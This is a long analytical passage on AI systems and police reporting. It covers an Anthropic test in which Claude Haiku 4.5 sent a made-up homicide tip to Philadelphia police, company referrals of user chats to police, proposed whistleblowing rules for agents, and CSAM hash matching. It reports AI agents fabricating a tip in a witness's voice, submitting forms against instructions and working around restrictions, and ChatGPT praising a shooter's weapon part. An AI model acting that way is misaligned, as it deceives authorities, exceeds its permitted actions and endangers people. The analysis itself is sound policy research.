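The site marked the message as spam, and it never reached the Real-Time Crime Center. Anthropic discovered the message on 28 September, 72 days later, and stopped the testing process, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Officers searched the site's records and found the submission only after the company told the police on 7 October. Anthropic and the police met on 8 October. The police announced the incident on 9 October, shortly before Anthropic published its own report.

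### Anthropic's explanation and the police's criticism

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. From the transcript, the company concluded that the model seemed to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it said further analysis might change its view.

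This explanation is plausible. A program that has to invent a task for a page with a tip form will probably fill in the form. The model had no tip to submit, so it wrote what such tips usually look like. If this is what happened, it is a different kind of case from the drug-trial test, where Opus 4 responded to evidence of a crime, though how well it judged that evidence is debatable. Haiku 4.5 apparently made no judgement about wrongdoing at all, so teaching a model when it is right to report someone would not have prevented the tip.

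Anthropic attributes most of the incidents in its report to what it calls "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* quotes this description. The description doesn't fit the Philadelphia tip very well, since nothing was blocking the model.

A stricter instruction might not have been enough either. Search Engine Journal describes another evaluation in which Anthropic asked the same model to stop before submitting a form. The model submitted it several times anyway because it expected one more confirmation page. An unreleased research model sent a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or it accidentally closed the copy. In both cases, the developer did not intend the agent to send the form, and the agent misjudged which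 click would send it. Keeping agents away from live forms during tests is more reliable than telling them not to submit the forms.

Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Previously, it had done this only for some high-risk and cybersecurity tests. It also dropped some public evaluations, took others offline, and began changing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions. Fox 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* reports that the company also introduced an extra validation step for future testing.

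The company also said its new safeguards blocked every reported incident when it tested them. That is a reasonable first check, but the company already knew about those incidents, so the test can't show how many unfamiliar ones would get through. The safeguards run during most evaluations and during Anthropic's own use of its most advanced models. In the report, Anthropic announced no change to web access in the products it sells. Customers also give agents vague or impossible tasks in those products, and many of the incidents began with such tasks.

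The police objected to the fabrication and called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. They said their own safeguards did not lessen the seriousness of an AI system posing as a person with knowledge of a homicide. Anthropic wrote that the incidents in its report had "minimal real-world impact", which does not necessarily contradict the police's view. Nothing Anthropic had in place stopped the tip, and the impact was small because the site marked the message as spam, for reasons officials have not explained.

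The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* calls the tip the first known instance of a rogue AI apparently trying to pass a bogus tip to the authorities. "Rogue" is a strong word for a model that its developer had set to work on random webpages without forbidding it to submit forms. "First known" is accurate but not reassuring, because the police had not noticed the message among their records, and the public knows of it only because Anthropic searched its transcripts and disclosed what it found. Anthropic expects to find more cases as it keeps searching. Its report covers only its own models, and police forces that accept anonymous tips can't easily count how many an AI wrote.

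According to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Trump administration officials responded on the day the report came out, saying they now require AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents that involve their models. In Philadelphia, the affected party was a police department. If an agent's tip had accused a resident, the resident would have had at least as much reason to want to be notified.

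### If the tip had named someone

An ordinary false tip in the same city gives some idea of what might have followed. On a Sunday night in January 2014, someone shot and killed Amber Long, 26, while robbing her and her mother. A caller told Philadelphia police that two particular men had done it. Police brought both men in for questioning, concluded they were not involved, and released them. By Tuesday, police had charged the caller, Lamar Beatty, with falsifying reports to police (Associated Press, 2014).

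Officers corrected the mistake within about two days, but only after questioning two innocent men about a murder. The department says that a person vets every tip before investigators follow it up, and that investigators treat a tip only as a lead and look for corroborating evidence. It's therefore unlikely that anyone would have gone to prison based only on a few sentences from Haiku 4.5. But looking for corroboration can mean visiting someone's home, asking their employer about them or bringing them in for questioning.

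An agent's accusation would have been harder to clear up than Beatty's. The two men in 2014 had to account for a recent night, but a page on a site for unsolved murders may concern a killing from years ago, and few people can prove where they were that long ago. Detectives would also have had no witness to question. A person who invents a sighting often contradicts himself when an officer asks for details, but the sender of the July tip did not exist and could not be contacted.

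The tip's accurate details would also have misled the police. An officer who checked the street it named against the case file would have found a match, which normally counts in a tip's favour. But the model had taken the street from the police's own page. A real witness and a program copying from that page would both name the right street, so the match is almost no evidence that the tip came from a witness (the likelihood ratio is about 1).

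An agent could pick up a name in the same way. If it could search the web, the names most closely associated with a murder would be those in old news coverage, such as a former partner, a witness, or someone the police questioned and released. Detectives already know about these people, so a new anonymous tip about one of them could look like independent confirmation of an old suspicion, even though the name came from that suspicion.

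The spam check might not have stopped a tip that accused someone by name. If the site rejected the July message because of its blank fields or something technical about the connection, naming someone would have made no difference. If it rejected the message because the text was vague, a more specific accusation might have got through. The police could tighten the check by refusing anonymous tips, but they would lose tips from the frightened witnesses for whom they left the fields optional.

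Anthropic called the police 81 days after the tip. If detectives had questioned a named person in July, they would not have learned until October that the tip came from an AI system. A developer that detects a false report quickly may not prevent the first police visit, but it could prevent the months of suspicion that follow.

### Rules for machines that report

Slavkovik and colleagues argue that in some settings an agent has a duty to pass on evidence of severe wrongdoing by the organisation that makes or deploys it, because users know very little about what companies do with their systems. They give the example of website banners that ask for consent to collect data. Earlier studies found that sites collected data even when visitors had not consented. A reporting function built into the banner software could detect this and inform the company. If the company did nothing, the function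 would report it to an auditor, and eventually to users and regulators.

They are equally firm that the duty does not extend to freestyle emails to "some authority or some social-media". They propose a mechanism that monitors for broken rules, accepts messages only through authorised channels, screens the claims, and protects both the reporter and those whom it might accuse falsely. Each disclosure enters the system as a record of who acted, when, in what context, with what evidence, through which channel and about whom. The system treats it as protected whistleblowing only if all of these conditions hold:

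1. The message discloses something that a secrecy rule covers, such as a duty of confidentiality.
2. It goes through an authorised whistleblowing channel.
3. It is about the producer, meaning the organisation that made or deployed the agent.
4. The agent had privileged access to the information because of its role.
5. The message alleges non-trivial wrongdoing.
6. The claim is coherent, and no highly reliable evidence, such as a system log, contradicts it.
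7. The message starts at the bottom of a ladder that runs from internal compliance to an independent auditor to a regulator. Only in urgent cases may the agent skip the first rung.

When a message passes, the system replaces the sender's identity with a pseudonym, locks the real identity in a vault that only designated investigators can open, and starts an investigation. If internal compliance fails to act within set limits, the case goes to the next level. When a message breaches secrecy through a reporting channel but fails one of the other conditions, the system treats it as an unauthorised disclosure and applies a sanction.

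Under these rules, Opus 4 would have had to write to the fictional drug company's compliance department first. Its message to the Food and Drug Administration would have been allowed only if the case was urgent and the agency was on the list of authorised channels. The rules include no step for contacting news organisations.

As written, the mechanism has no response to the Philadelphia tip, an invented claim about a third party. The tip was about a stranger and not the producer, so it was not whistleblowing, and the model had made it up, so it was not an unauthorised disclosure either. The gap exists partly because Slavkovik and colleagues call their proposal a sketch and deliberately restrict it to reports about producers, though they list false reports among the abuses that a full design must guard against. Authorised channels would have helped only if the agent's tools had enforced them,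 because a model that can fill in any web form can also submit a police form.

The sixth condition matters most for people who have done nothing wrong, but it is weaker than it looks because it requires only that the evidence not contradict the claim, not that it support it. A careful screener would have caught the Philadelphia tip, since nobody can match a description that the page does not contain. The condition would not protect the innocent drug company, because nothing in the files open to the agent contradicts the suspicion of fraud. Slavkovik and colleagues also write that an agent can see the specification its producer wrote and the tasks the producer set, but not how the producer behaves, so it has to infer misconduct from a partial view.

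AI agents would therefore have to rely mostly on the first step, reporting internally. Compliance staff can check the other folder or phone the statistician, and close the case in an afternoon without anyone outside the organisation hearing her name. But they work for the accused organisation, so if its managers ordered the fraud, the staff may bury the complaint or warn the people responsible.

The exception for urgent cases exists partly for that reason, but the proposal doesn't define "urgent". Fraud in a trial of a medicine about to go on sale would look urgent to almost anyone. If the agent decides which cases are urgent, it can skip the step that protects innocent people whenever it is confident in its case, and the system again relies on the agent's judgement. Instead, a person would have to decide, or a narrow written list would have to define the urgent cases.

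Slavkovik and colleagues offer no comparable procedure for reports about users, and they personally favour very strong privacy in the home. They cite an earlier proposal, Jiminy, a component that weighs the arguments for breaking confidentiality, for example when a smart speaker overhears people planning a terrorist attack.

### Whether false reports are the larger danger

Someone could accept all of this and still think that agents shouldn't send reports outside the organisation, because false reports would outnumber true ones. The quantities that determine whether this is true haven't been measured well, but a hypothetical example shows which ones matter.

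Suppose agents review documents for companies a million times a year, and 1 review in 10,000, or 100 in total, involves files that show serious fraud. If the agents report 80% of those cases and wrongly report 0.1% of the rest, they make 80 true reports and about 1,000 false ones. Suppose also that a reader who knows the business can recognise 95% of the false reports as mistakes, and that internal compliance departments suppress half of the true ones.

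| Who reads the agent's message first | True reports reaching the regulator | False reports reaching the regulator | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Internal compliance | 40 | 50 | 44% |
| Independent auditor | 80 | 50 | 62% |

Sending everything to the regulator catches the most fraud but also reports 1,000 innocent companies. Internal compliance spares 950 of those companies but leaves 40 frauds hidden. The auditor does best on the two measures combined, but using one requires paying for 1,080 investigations to uncover 80 frauds. It makes sense to start with internal compliance where most companies are honest and auditors are expensive, and with the auditor where the people under suspicion also control the compliance department.

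If the agents' false-positive rate were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, they would send about 10 false reports with the 80 true ones, and nearly nine in ten reports would be correct even before anyone reviewed them. The case against letting agents report wrongdoing therefore depends on the false-positive rate, which tests like the one with the fictional drug company can't estimate.

The example treats each mistake as independent, which understates the risk from the agents. Human employees misread documents in different ways, but a million copies of one model would tend to misread a document in the same way. If the model mistakes a legitimate accounting practice for fraud, every company that uses the practice could be reported in the same month. An investigator might take hundreds of similar reports caused by one error as a sign of an industry-wide scandal.

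Supporters of reporting can point out that silence also harms people. If a company hands its paperwork to agents, there may soon be no employee who has read the files and could go to a regulator. But an agent that finds something suspicious has options besides reporting it or ignoring it. Slavkovik and colleagues mention earlier research on "rebel agents", which can refuse a goal or part of a plan, and on robots that decline instructions. An agent that refuses to process the trial data, and tells the person who assigned the work why, stops helping with the possible fraud. If it has misunderstood, the person can explain, and no outsider has received an accusation.

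Refusing does little to stop a guilty manager, since he can give the work to someone else. Whether that limitation is acceptable depends on how often the person using the agent is the culprit and how often a regulator would have acted on the agent's report. Regulators have good reason to set aside unsolicited emails from software, particularly after Philadelphia.

The O'Reilly commentary argued that once people know an AI system can inform the police, legislators and law enforcement will insist that it does, taking the choice away from developers. It described a similar case from the writer's summer at Bell Labs in 1977, when a colleague worked out how to count the coins that callers had lost in pay phones on failed calls. The manager immediately declared that the conversation had never happened. In most states, money owed to people who can't be traced goes to the state, so regulators might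 have demanded the money if they had learned that the phone company could calculate the sum.

OpenAI promised Canada direct contacts with the police, which supports part of the prediction, though the promise covers only referrals. After an AI agent wrote to the police on its own, the city of Philadelphia asked technology companies to make sure that their systems submit nothing false, and said it would explore new local, state and federal regulation.

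## ChatGPT and Claude conversations passed to police

Unlike the Philadelphia tip, a referral to the police is a deliberate decision by someone at OpenAI or Anthropic who has read the customer's conversation. The customer may first learn of it when officers arrive.

### From a typed message to a police officer

At OpenAI, software flags ChatGPT conversations, staff review them, and investigators look further into the few that suggest serious real-world harm. The company notifies the police only if it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". According to a description OpenAI published in April 2026, the software includes reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in stages before answering), and mental health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases.

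A reviewer can ban someone by deciding that their words break a rule, but to refer someone to the police, the company has to predict what the person will do next, which their words may not show. Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, told a British public inquiry in November 2026 that experts on the legal team make these judgement calls, according to *Southport Inquiry*, Head Topics' digest of his evidence. In the internal dispute of 2025, the legal team wanted fewer referrals.

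Anthropic has published much less about its process. In the privacy policy that took effect on 10 September 2026, it reserves the right to tell the police about a user when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent "serious harm to any person or to property". The harm doesn't have to be imminent. Most of what the public knows about the procedure comes from a Florida arrest report summarised by Tom's Hardware. According to the report, Anthropic monitors chats for key phrases and threatening content, and passes some of them to human reviewers depending on how severe they look.

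As written, Anthropic's policies set a stricter standard for giving police a user's chats when an officer asks for them in an emergency than when the company volunteers them. On its help pages, Anthropic makes an exception to its rules on government requests when an emergency may cause "imminent physical harm or death".

These documents don't show how strict the reviewers are in practice. Anthropic's staff may refer only the most alarming cases. OpenAI's rules are looser than its April description suggests. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026), a study of 27 public documents from six American AI companies, found that OpenAI's privacy policy still allows it to share data with governments to protect rights and property. OpenAI hasn't said whether the privacy policy or the April description governs a referral.

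### Two hundred referrals in a quarter

Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting of February 2026, OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Mint, citing the Wall Street Journal. On 30 October 2026, the company announced that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter. That is a rate of over 800 a year, about 27 to 53 times the earlier rate.

The two figures may not count the same thing. The older one comes from people familiar with the company's work and the newer one from the company. Head Topics reports that the 200 referrals concerned credible and imminent attack planning. But Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI's announcement linked to two news stories as examples, one of them about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The category is therefore probably wider than planned attacks.

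By July 2025, around 10% of the world's adults had started using ChatGPT, according to a study that Cheon and colleagues cite. That is more than half a billion people, so even 200 referrals by OpenAI in the quarter amount to roughly one user in 2.5 million, or a smaller share if the service has grown since.

OpenAI's referral rate compares all referrals, right and wrong, with all users, so it doesn't measure precision, the share of referrals that are right. The rate would be one user in 2.5 million whether 180 of the 200 people referred were planning violence or only 20 were. A low rate therefore doesn't show that the company refers only the clearest cases.

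The low rate limits both the number of innocent people affected and the number of attackers caught. Even if every referral was wrong, OpenAI reported a few hundred innocent people in three months, far fewer than the invented company's 100,000 false alerts a year. But if 1 user in 100,000 were planning serious violence, as in that example, half a billion users would include 5,000 planners, and 800 referrals a year could cover at most 16% of them. Either planners are much rarer than that or OpenAI misses most of them.

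OpenAI's record from the years when it made 15 to 30 referrals wouldn't establish its current precision either, even if the company published it. Suppose 24 of 30 people referred in an earlier year were planning violence, a precision of 80%. If the company now refers 800 people a year, the extra 770 are mostly cases it would once have judged too weak. If 30% of those 770 are real, the company makes 255 true reports and 545 false ones, and its precision falls to about 32%. It would also identify about ten times as many people planning violence, so the looser policy could still be better. Part of the increase may come from more people using ChatGPT or the software finding more cases, rather than from a lower threshold.

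Rijo lists what OpenAI left out of the announcement:

- the countries and agencies that received the referrals
- how many concerned a threat to a specific person
- how many led to arrests or charges
- the totals for earlier quarters
- the number of users or conversations from which the referrals came.

OpenAI has not published how many alerts its reviewers dismiss, or how often the police conclude that a referred person posed no danger. It may not know the second figure, since police generally have no reason to tell a company how a case ended.

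The companies publish more about government requests than about the cases they refer to police themselves. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI counted ten and disclosed data in response to one. That count excludes OpenAI's own referrals. Anthropic's figures for the same half-year also exclude its own referrals and include no emergency requests, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI now sends the police far more cases than the police bring to it as emergencies.

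Anthropic's published figures on appeals show that some of its bans were mistakes. In the first half of 2025, it received about 35,000 appeals from banned users and reversed about 1,000 bans, or 3% of those appealed. This isn't an error rate, because many people banned by mistake probably opened another account or gave up. There is no such figure for referrals to police, since people can't appeal against a decision they don't know about.

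OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. Rijo points out that the company has not committed to publishing any particular figures. The most useful would be the number of referrals that, some months later, evidence had confirmed, shown to be wrong, or left unresolved. If 40 of 200 were confirmed, 60 were wrong and 100 were unresolved, the share of correct referrals would be between 20% and 70%. That range is wide, but it would be the first published estimate of how often the company's referrals are correct.

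### What followed for the people reported

Darren Zhou's case is the clearest example of a referral resolved in court. In March 2026 he wrote to ChatGPT about killing his ex-girlfriend, who could have been in danger, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In August he pleaded guilty in Florida to charges that included written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation.

The case against the Florida woman who calls her Claude chats a diary is at an earlier stage. According to the arrest report, she wrote on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and mentioned a new gun the next day. Anthropic's reviewers reported her, officers detained her at home without incident, and court records list a felony charge dated 30 September. The court scheduled her arraignment, where defendants enter a plea, for 2 November.

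The charge depends partly on who could read the diary. Florida's statute covers threats that someone sends or posts "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". She wrote to a program, but Anthropic's staff can read what users type, and one of them did. If that counts, the company's monitoring turns a private threat into one that another person may view. Cheon and colleagues think the question needs a separate legal judgement, because some laws on threats assume that the writer communicated the threat to somebody. Even if a court decides that the statute doesn't apply, the referral won't necessarily have been false, because she may have meant the threat. Anthropic had to decide whether to refer her before anyone knew if she did.

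Two threats in Claude chats in August led to different results. On 11 August, a 22-year-old man in San Antonio, Texas, allegedly asked about shooting at a nearby elementary school. The FBI alerted the local police, who arrested him on a felony charge of making a terroristic threat. On 14 August, a user in San Francisco threatened Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and claimed to have bought an AR-15, a semi-automatic rifle. Anthropic notified the police, who did not arrest the user, and prosecutors brought no charge. The user may have been venting or may have had a rifle. There is no public finding either way, so the case is unresolved.

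The San Francisco threat was against the chief executive of Anthropic, which reported it, and the South Korean user had threatened Anthropic's headquarters. Reviewers are bound to take a threat to colleagues personally, so they could report it on weaker evidence. They could also be better informed about it, because Anthropic knows where its chief executive is and whether he is already receiving threats.

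The Brazilian man whom OpenAI reported over messages about killing his eight-year-old son is a 36-year-old farmer from the state of Espírito Santo. According to the accusation, the chats went on for two months and also covered attacking police officers. OpenAI's information reached Brazil's Ministry of Justice through the FBI, as Rijo describes. The farmer left custody on 13 August after 54 days, wearing an electronic bracelet and under orders to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

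If the lawyer is right, the police were missing evidence that could be important. ChatGPT's replies could show that it and the man were writing a story, or that it introduced the violent details and he went along with them. They could also show that it urged him to get help and he kept planning. A reviewer at OpenAI can read the surrounding conversation, which the company presents as a safeguard against misreading. An investigator who receives only half of the conversation can't check whether the reviewer interpreted it correctly.

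OpenAI's October announcement linked to a news story about this man to support its claim that its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". No court has found that he had a plot. He went into custody in about the third week of June, so the referral that led to his arrest can't be among the company's third-quarter referrals.

The public cases can't be used to estimate precision. Reporters usually learn about a referral from an arrest or a court file, so people the police visited and left alone rarely make the news. The WSJ's sources described a case in which OpenAI reported a Tennessee high-school student because the student seemed to be planning a school shooting, but even there, Mint's account doesn't give the outcome.

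### Two people OpenAI did not report

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. She then drove to the secondary school, where she killed five pupils aged 12 and 13, a member of staff, and herself. Two other people were severely wounded, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026).

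OpenAI had closed her account in June 2025, after she described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. Some employees thought the descriptions could be a sign of real violence to come and wanted to alert the police, but the company's leaders saw no imminent plan and decided against it. OpenAI now says it would refer the same account to the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town.

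She kept using ChatGPT after her account was closed. Mother Jones reviewed material from her chat history and describes repeated conversations between June 2025 and February 2026 about building and using firearms. In September, three months after the ban, she asked for advice on testing a gun's magazine. A week later she uploaded a photograph of a magazine she had 3D-printed, which she said held 35 rounds, and ChatGPT complimented her on it. She also discussed explosives and methods of suicide, and got ChatGPT to estimate how many people a shooting might kill.

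OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had found her second account only after police identified her as the killer. Cheon and colleagues argue that the case depended on OpenAI's threshold for referral, since its software and staff had already found the June conversations. That is true of June, but by the autumn the evidence was much stronger, with a weapon part and a photograph, and the company had lost track of her. A lower threshold would have helped only if OpenAI had applied it in June. Better detection of returning banned users might have helped in September without changing the threshold.

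Nobody can know whether a report in June 2025 would have saved anyone. Officers might have removed weapons or warned the family. They might also have found a teenager with violent fantasies and no plan and taken no action, in which case the report would have looked like a false alarm, at least until February.

OpenAI's staff also debated whether to report a teenager in Texas. After school, he had ChatGPT act out a shooting of his teachers and classmates for hours at a time. He uploaded pictures of himself holding a gun, a map of his school, and photographs of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing. ChatGPT suggested where he should enter the building. The company's leaders decided not to report him, and none of the employees who spoke to the Wall Street Journal knew of any violence by him since.

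His case is weak evidence that restraint works. If a boy who writes such things has a 5% chance of attacking his school, then 19 times out of 20 no attack will follow when a company doesn't report him. Yet a 5% chance that several children die would justify a report under almost any weighing of the harms.

The two cases show how poorly text predicts violence. Based on public information, which may be incomplete, the Texas teenager's chats would probably have looked more dangerous to a reviewer than Van Rootselaar's did in June 2025. He had a gun in his hands and a plan of a real school, and OpenAI has described nothing comparable from her first account.

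Supporters of more referrals can point to other attacks. Tech Against Terrorism, a think tank, has recorded more than 30 publicly known cases worldwide in which people used AI to prepare or carry out violence, and links them to over 70 deaths, according to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*. The cases involve eleven AI models. The list is short compared with OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter, but this is only weak evidence that most people OpenAI refers would never have attacked anyone. The list can't include attacks that referrals prevented, and it might leave out threats to one person, which many referrals may concern.

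### When officers arrive unannounced

OpenAI gave distress as a reason for restraint, and the evidence for that distress consists of individual cases, such as the Connecticut girl whom police visited over an old poem. OpenAI has not published the outcomes of police visits that follow its referrals. Some go quietly, as the visit to the Florida woman in Bonita Springs did. Cheon and colleagues cite a 2019 article by the legal scholar Mason Marks, who warned that automated suicide detection on social media can lead to confrontations with police or unnecessary hospital stays.

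A police visit based on a chat has a particular danger because officers prepare for what the transcript describes, and the transcripts that pass review are the ones that mention guns. Someone who invents an AR-15 to sound frightening may face the most heavily armed response, even though the report is wrong because the gun doesn't exist. Officers can't know beforehand that the gun is invented, and it would be reckless to assume so.

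Police may not be able to investigate every report properly if companies send more of them. At the same British inquiry, a barrister pressed YouTube's head of UK public policy, Alexander Rawle, on why the site doesn't report all the hate speech it removes. Rawle answered that the volume makes this impractical and police would be "inundated", according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. YouTube has an interest in saying so, and OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter, spread over many countries, are far below that volume. But OpenAI has already gone from 30 referrals a year to 800 and could send many more, which would leave officers less time for each one.

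OpenAI has begun to use measures less severe than calling the police. Since July 2026 it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*. ChatGPT will soon be able to end a chat when a user keeps fixating on hurting someone, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. A mistake with any of these measures harms an innocent person much less than a police visit does.

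They also protect fewer people. Parents hear nothing if they haven't linked their accounts, and a family member isn't always the right person to tell. In the Brazilian case the suspect was the parent, and Van Rootselaar's mother was the first person she killed. Ending a chat early can also leave reviewers with less information. The Texas teenager's long sessions were disturbing partly because he kept returning to them and adding details.

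### Whether people stop asking for help

People also use chatbots to talk about thoughts they are ashamed of, including violent ones they have no wish to act on. If they expect the company to call the police, they may say less, and some will stop talking about these thoughts with the only listener they were willing to tell. Counts of false reports would miss this harm, because the people who suffer it are never reported.

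Cheon and colleagues collect the evidence for such an effect, most of which concerns government surveillance. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how widely American intelligence agencies monitored the internet, views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell. People also searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the government. In a survey published in 2017, most respondents said they would be "more careful" with their searches if they knew the government was watching.

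These findings make an effect on chatbot users plausible but don't establish it. People can easily give up looking up an article about terrorism, whereas someone in distress at night may have nowhere else to turn. Survey answers about being "more careful" also don't measure what people do. The closest evidence is a 2019 study of patients, in which some hid suicidal thoughts from their clinicians because they feared coercive intervention. Nobody has yet shown that chatbot users do the same, and Cheon and colleagues recommend surveys to find out.

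In many American states, therapists may or must act when a patient seriously threatens somebody, and people still go to therapy, so the possibility of a police report may not stop people from confiding in chatbots. But therapists owe patients confidentiality the rest of the time and can explain the exception at the first appointment. Chatbot companies owe users no professional duty of confidentiality. To learn when a company may share their conversations, users have to compare several policy documents, which they may never read.

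The effect probably differs between people in distress and people planning an attack. Suicidal users have the least reason to fear OpenAI, which stated in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, but this helps them only if they know about it. The other five companies' documents don't rule out such referrals.

Someone planning an attack, on the other hand, has a strong reason to learn how the monitoring works and avoid it. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, told the British inquiry that people can download open-weight models (AI models that anyone can run on their own computer) and remove the safety limits. No company reviews those conversations. If careful planners leave and impulsive people who type threats in anger stay, a smaller share of the remaining users will be planning attacks, and a smaller share of referrals will be correct. Publicity about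 referrals could therefore make them less accurate, even if the reviewers work as before.

### Judging referrals by contextual integrity

Cheon and colleagues judge the companies by *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It holds that people always share information within some setting, and that each setting has its own norms about where the information may go. A patient who tells a doctor about heavy drinking expects a specialist to hear of it, but not an employer. A doctor who tells the employer violates the patient's privacy, even though the patient had already told someone. The theory describes any flow of information by five things: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the condition under which it moves, such as consent or a legal duty. Changing any one of them creates a new flow that needs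 its own justification.

A referral changes who reads a conversation and why. A user types to get an answer. Software then scans the conversation for danger, an employee reads it to decide whether to call the police, and the police receive it along with the user's account details. A prosecutor may then use it to punish the user, although the company handed it over to prevent harm. Some of these changes look small one at a time, so Cheon and colleagues compare each with the original conversation as well as with the step before it.

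The paper derives eight conditions for referring a conversation to police, largely from American rules that let doctors, therapists and email providers break confidentiality in an emergency. A referral that fails a "required" condition can't be justified. One that fails a "presumptive" condition needs a narrow exception that the company published in advance. "Recommended" conditions add protection but are not essential.

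| Condition for a justified referral | Strength | What the six companies disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
| The harm is imminent | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
| It is apparent who or what is at risk | Presumptive | No company requires it |
| A person decides, on facts in the chat, and the company publishes which facts count | Required | Only OpenAI describes human review; none publishes the deciding facts |
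| Police receive only risks to others, not self-harm | Recommended | OpenAI only |
| The company passes on no more than necessary and discloses what kinds of information | Required | Microsoft comes closest |
| The state separately controls use of the chat to punish its author | Recommended, for the state | Not assessed |
| Notice of the rules in advance; notice to the user afterwards | Required; recommended | Only OpenAI publishes both procedure and criteria; none promises notice afterwards |

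OpenAI does well here only because Cheon and colleagues decided that a specific notice about referrals should override a general privacy policy. If the privacy policies take precedence, no company limits its referrals to threats to life. The three people who scored the documents all co-wrote the paper, and they disagreed on 7 of 48 judgements. Policy documents also can't show how staff behave, so a company with vague rules could have excellent reviewers, or the reverse.

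Cheon and colleagues start from the assumption that a company should use conversations only to provide answers and must justify doing anything more. They acknowledge that this is a moral choice, not a norm they observed among users. Someone who started from the safety of potential victims would ask the company to justify staying silent, and might accept many more referrals to police on the same facts.

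Tumbler Ridge is the hardest case for their conditions. A strict rule on imminence would have excused OpenAI's decision, so they allow a narrow exception. A company may refer someone who has named no date or target if there is concrete evidence of means and preparations, and a human reviewer has confirmed that the person intends to attack and has a realistic chance of carrying it out. This exception would probably have covered Van Rootselaar's later conversations, if anyone at OpenAI had connected them to her. Going by public accounts, it probably wouldn't have covered those of June 2025, which described violence but included no known preparations. In the Texas teenager's case, the outcome would depend on whether a reviewer took his role-play as a real intention to attack.

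The Brazilian case shows a problem with giving police no more than necessary. Cheon and colleagues suggest that companies send relevant excerpts and that police use legal process to get the rest. This protects some of the user's privacy, but excerpts chosen because they sound dangerous are easy to misread. The man in Espírito Santo may have spent weeks in custody partly because investigators saw too little of his conversation. A better rule would leave out unrelated chats but include both sides of the exchange that prompted the report.

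Their proposal on punishment would give people like the Florida woman another safeguard. Before prosecutors could charge a user over the chat itself, a court would have to review whether the referral met the first four conditions and whether the user had done anything beyond typing. Prosecutors could still use the chat as ordinary evidence of another crime.

Cheon and colleagues recommend, but do not require, that companies tell users about a referral once the danger has passed, because none of the rules they drew on requires it. They concede that telling users could obstruct an investigation, and they would let companies delay the notice or omit it. But five of the six companies already say they tell users about government requests for their data, and Google and Meta promise to do so after an emergency ends. If OpenAI and Anthropic did the same for their own referrals, people the police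 had quietly investigated and then dropped could point out what the reviewers had misunderstood.

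## Photos and files scanned for child sexual abuse material

OpenAI made 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material from January to June 2026, more than 300 for each police referral at the rate of 200 referrals a quarter it reached that autumn. American companies can choose whether to tell the police about a threat of violence, but federal law requires them to report abuse material once they know about it, and many run software that looks for it. Companies have made these reports since the 1990s, and the German police count how many of those they receive describe a crime, a count that is missing for the referrals.

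### Fingerprints and classifiers

The older of the two detection methods finds pictures that someone has already identified as abuse. A program converts each known picture into a short string of numbers, called a hash or fingerprint, and stores it in a list. When a user uploads a photo, the program computes its fingerprint and looks for it in the list.

An ordinary computer hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so an offender could defeat it by cropping the picture. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft released in 2009, can still match a photo after someone makes small changes to it (Hill, 2022, *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor*). Tools of this kind typically shrink the picture, remove the colour and measure how the brightness changes from one part to the next. Two pictures match if their measurements differ by less than a set limit. A higher limit catches more altered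 copies but also wrongly matches more unrelated pictures.

The risk of a false match also grows with the number of fingerprints on the list. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house, had shared more than 12.1 million fingerprints with 78 companies by the end of 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Suppose a harmless photo has a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching any one entry. Its chance of matching at least one of 12.1 million entries is then about 1 in 83,000, and a service that receives a billion photos a day would get about 12,000 false matches daily. To get only one a day, the company would need a limit strict enough to reduce the chance per entry to about 1 in 12 quadrillion. It can set such a limit, but it would then miss more altered copies of the listed images.

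False matches are also easy to recognise, since a reviewer who opens the file will usually see a picture unrelated to abuse. A wrong entry in the list would do more damage, because the software would flag every copy of that picture on every service that uses the list. NCMEC's analysts look at an image at least three times before adding it.

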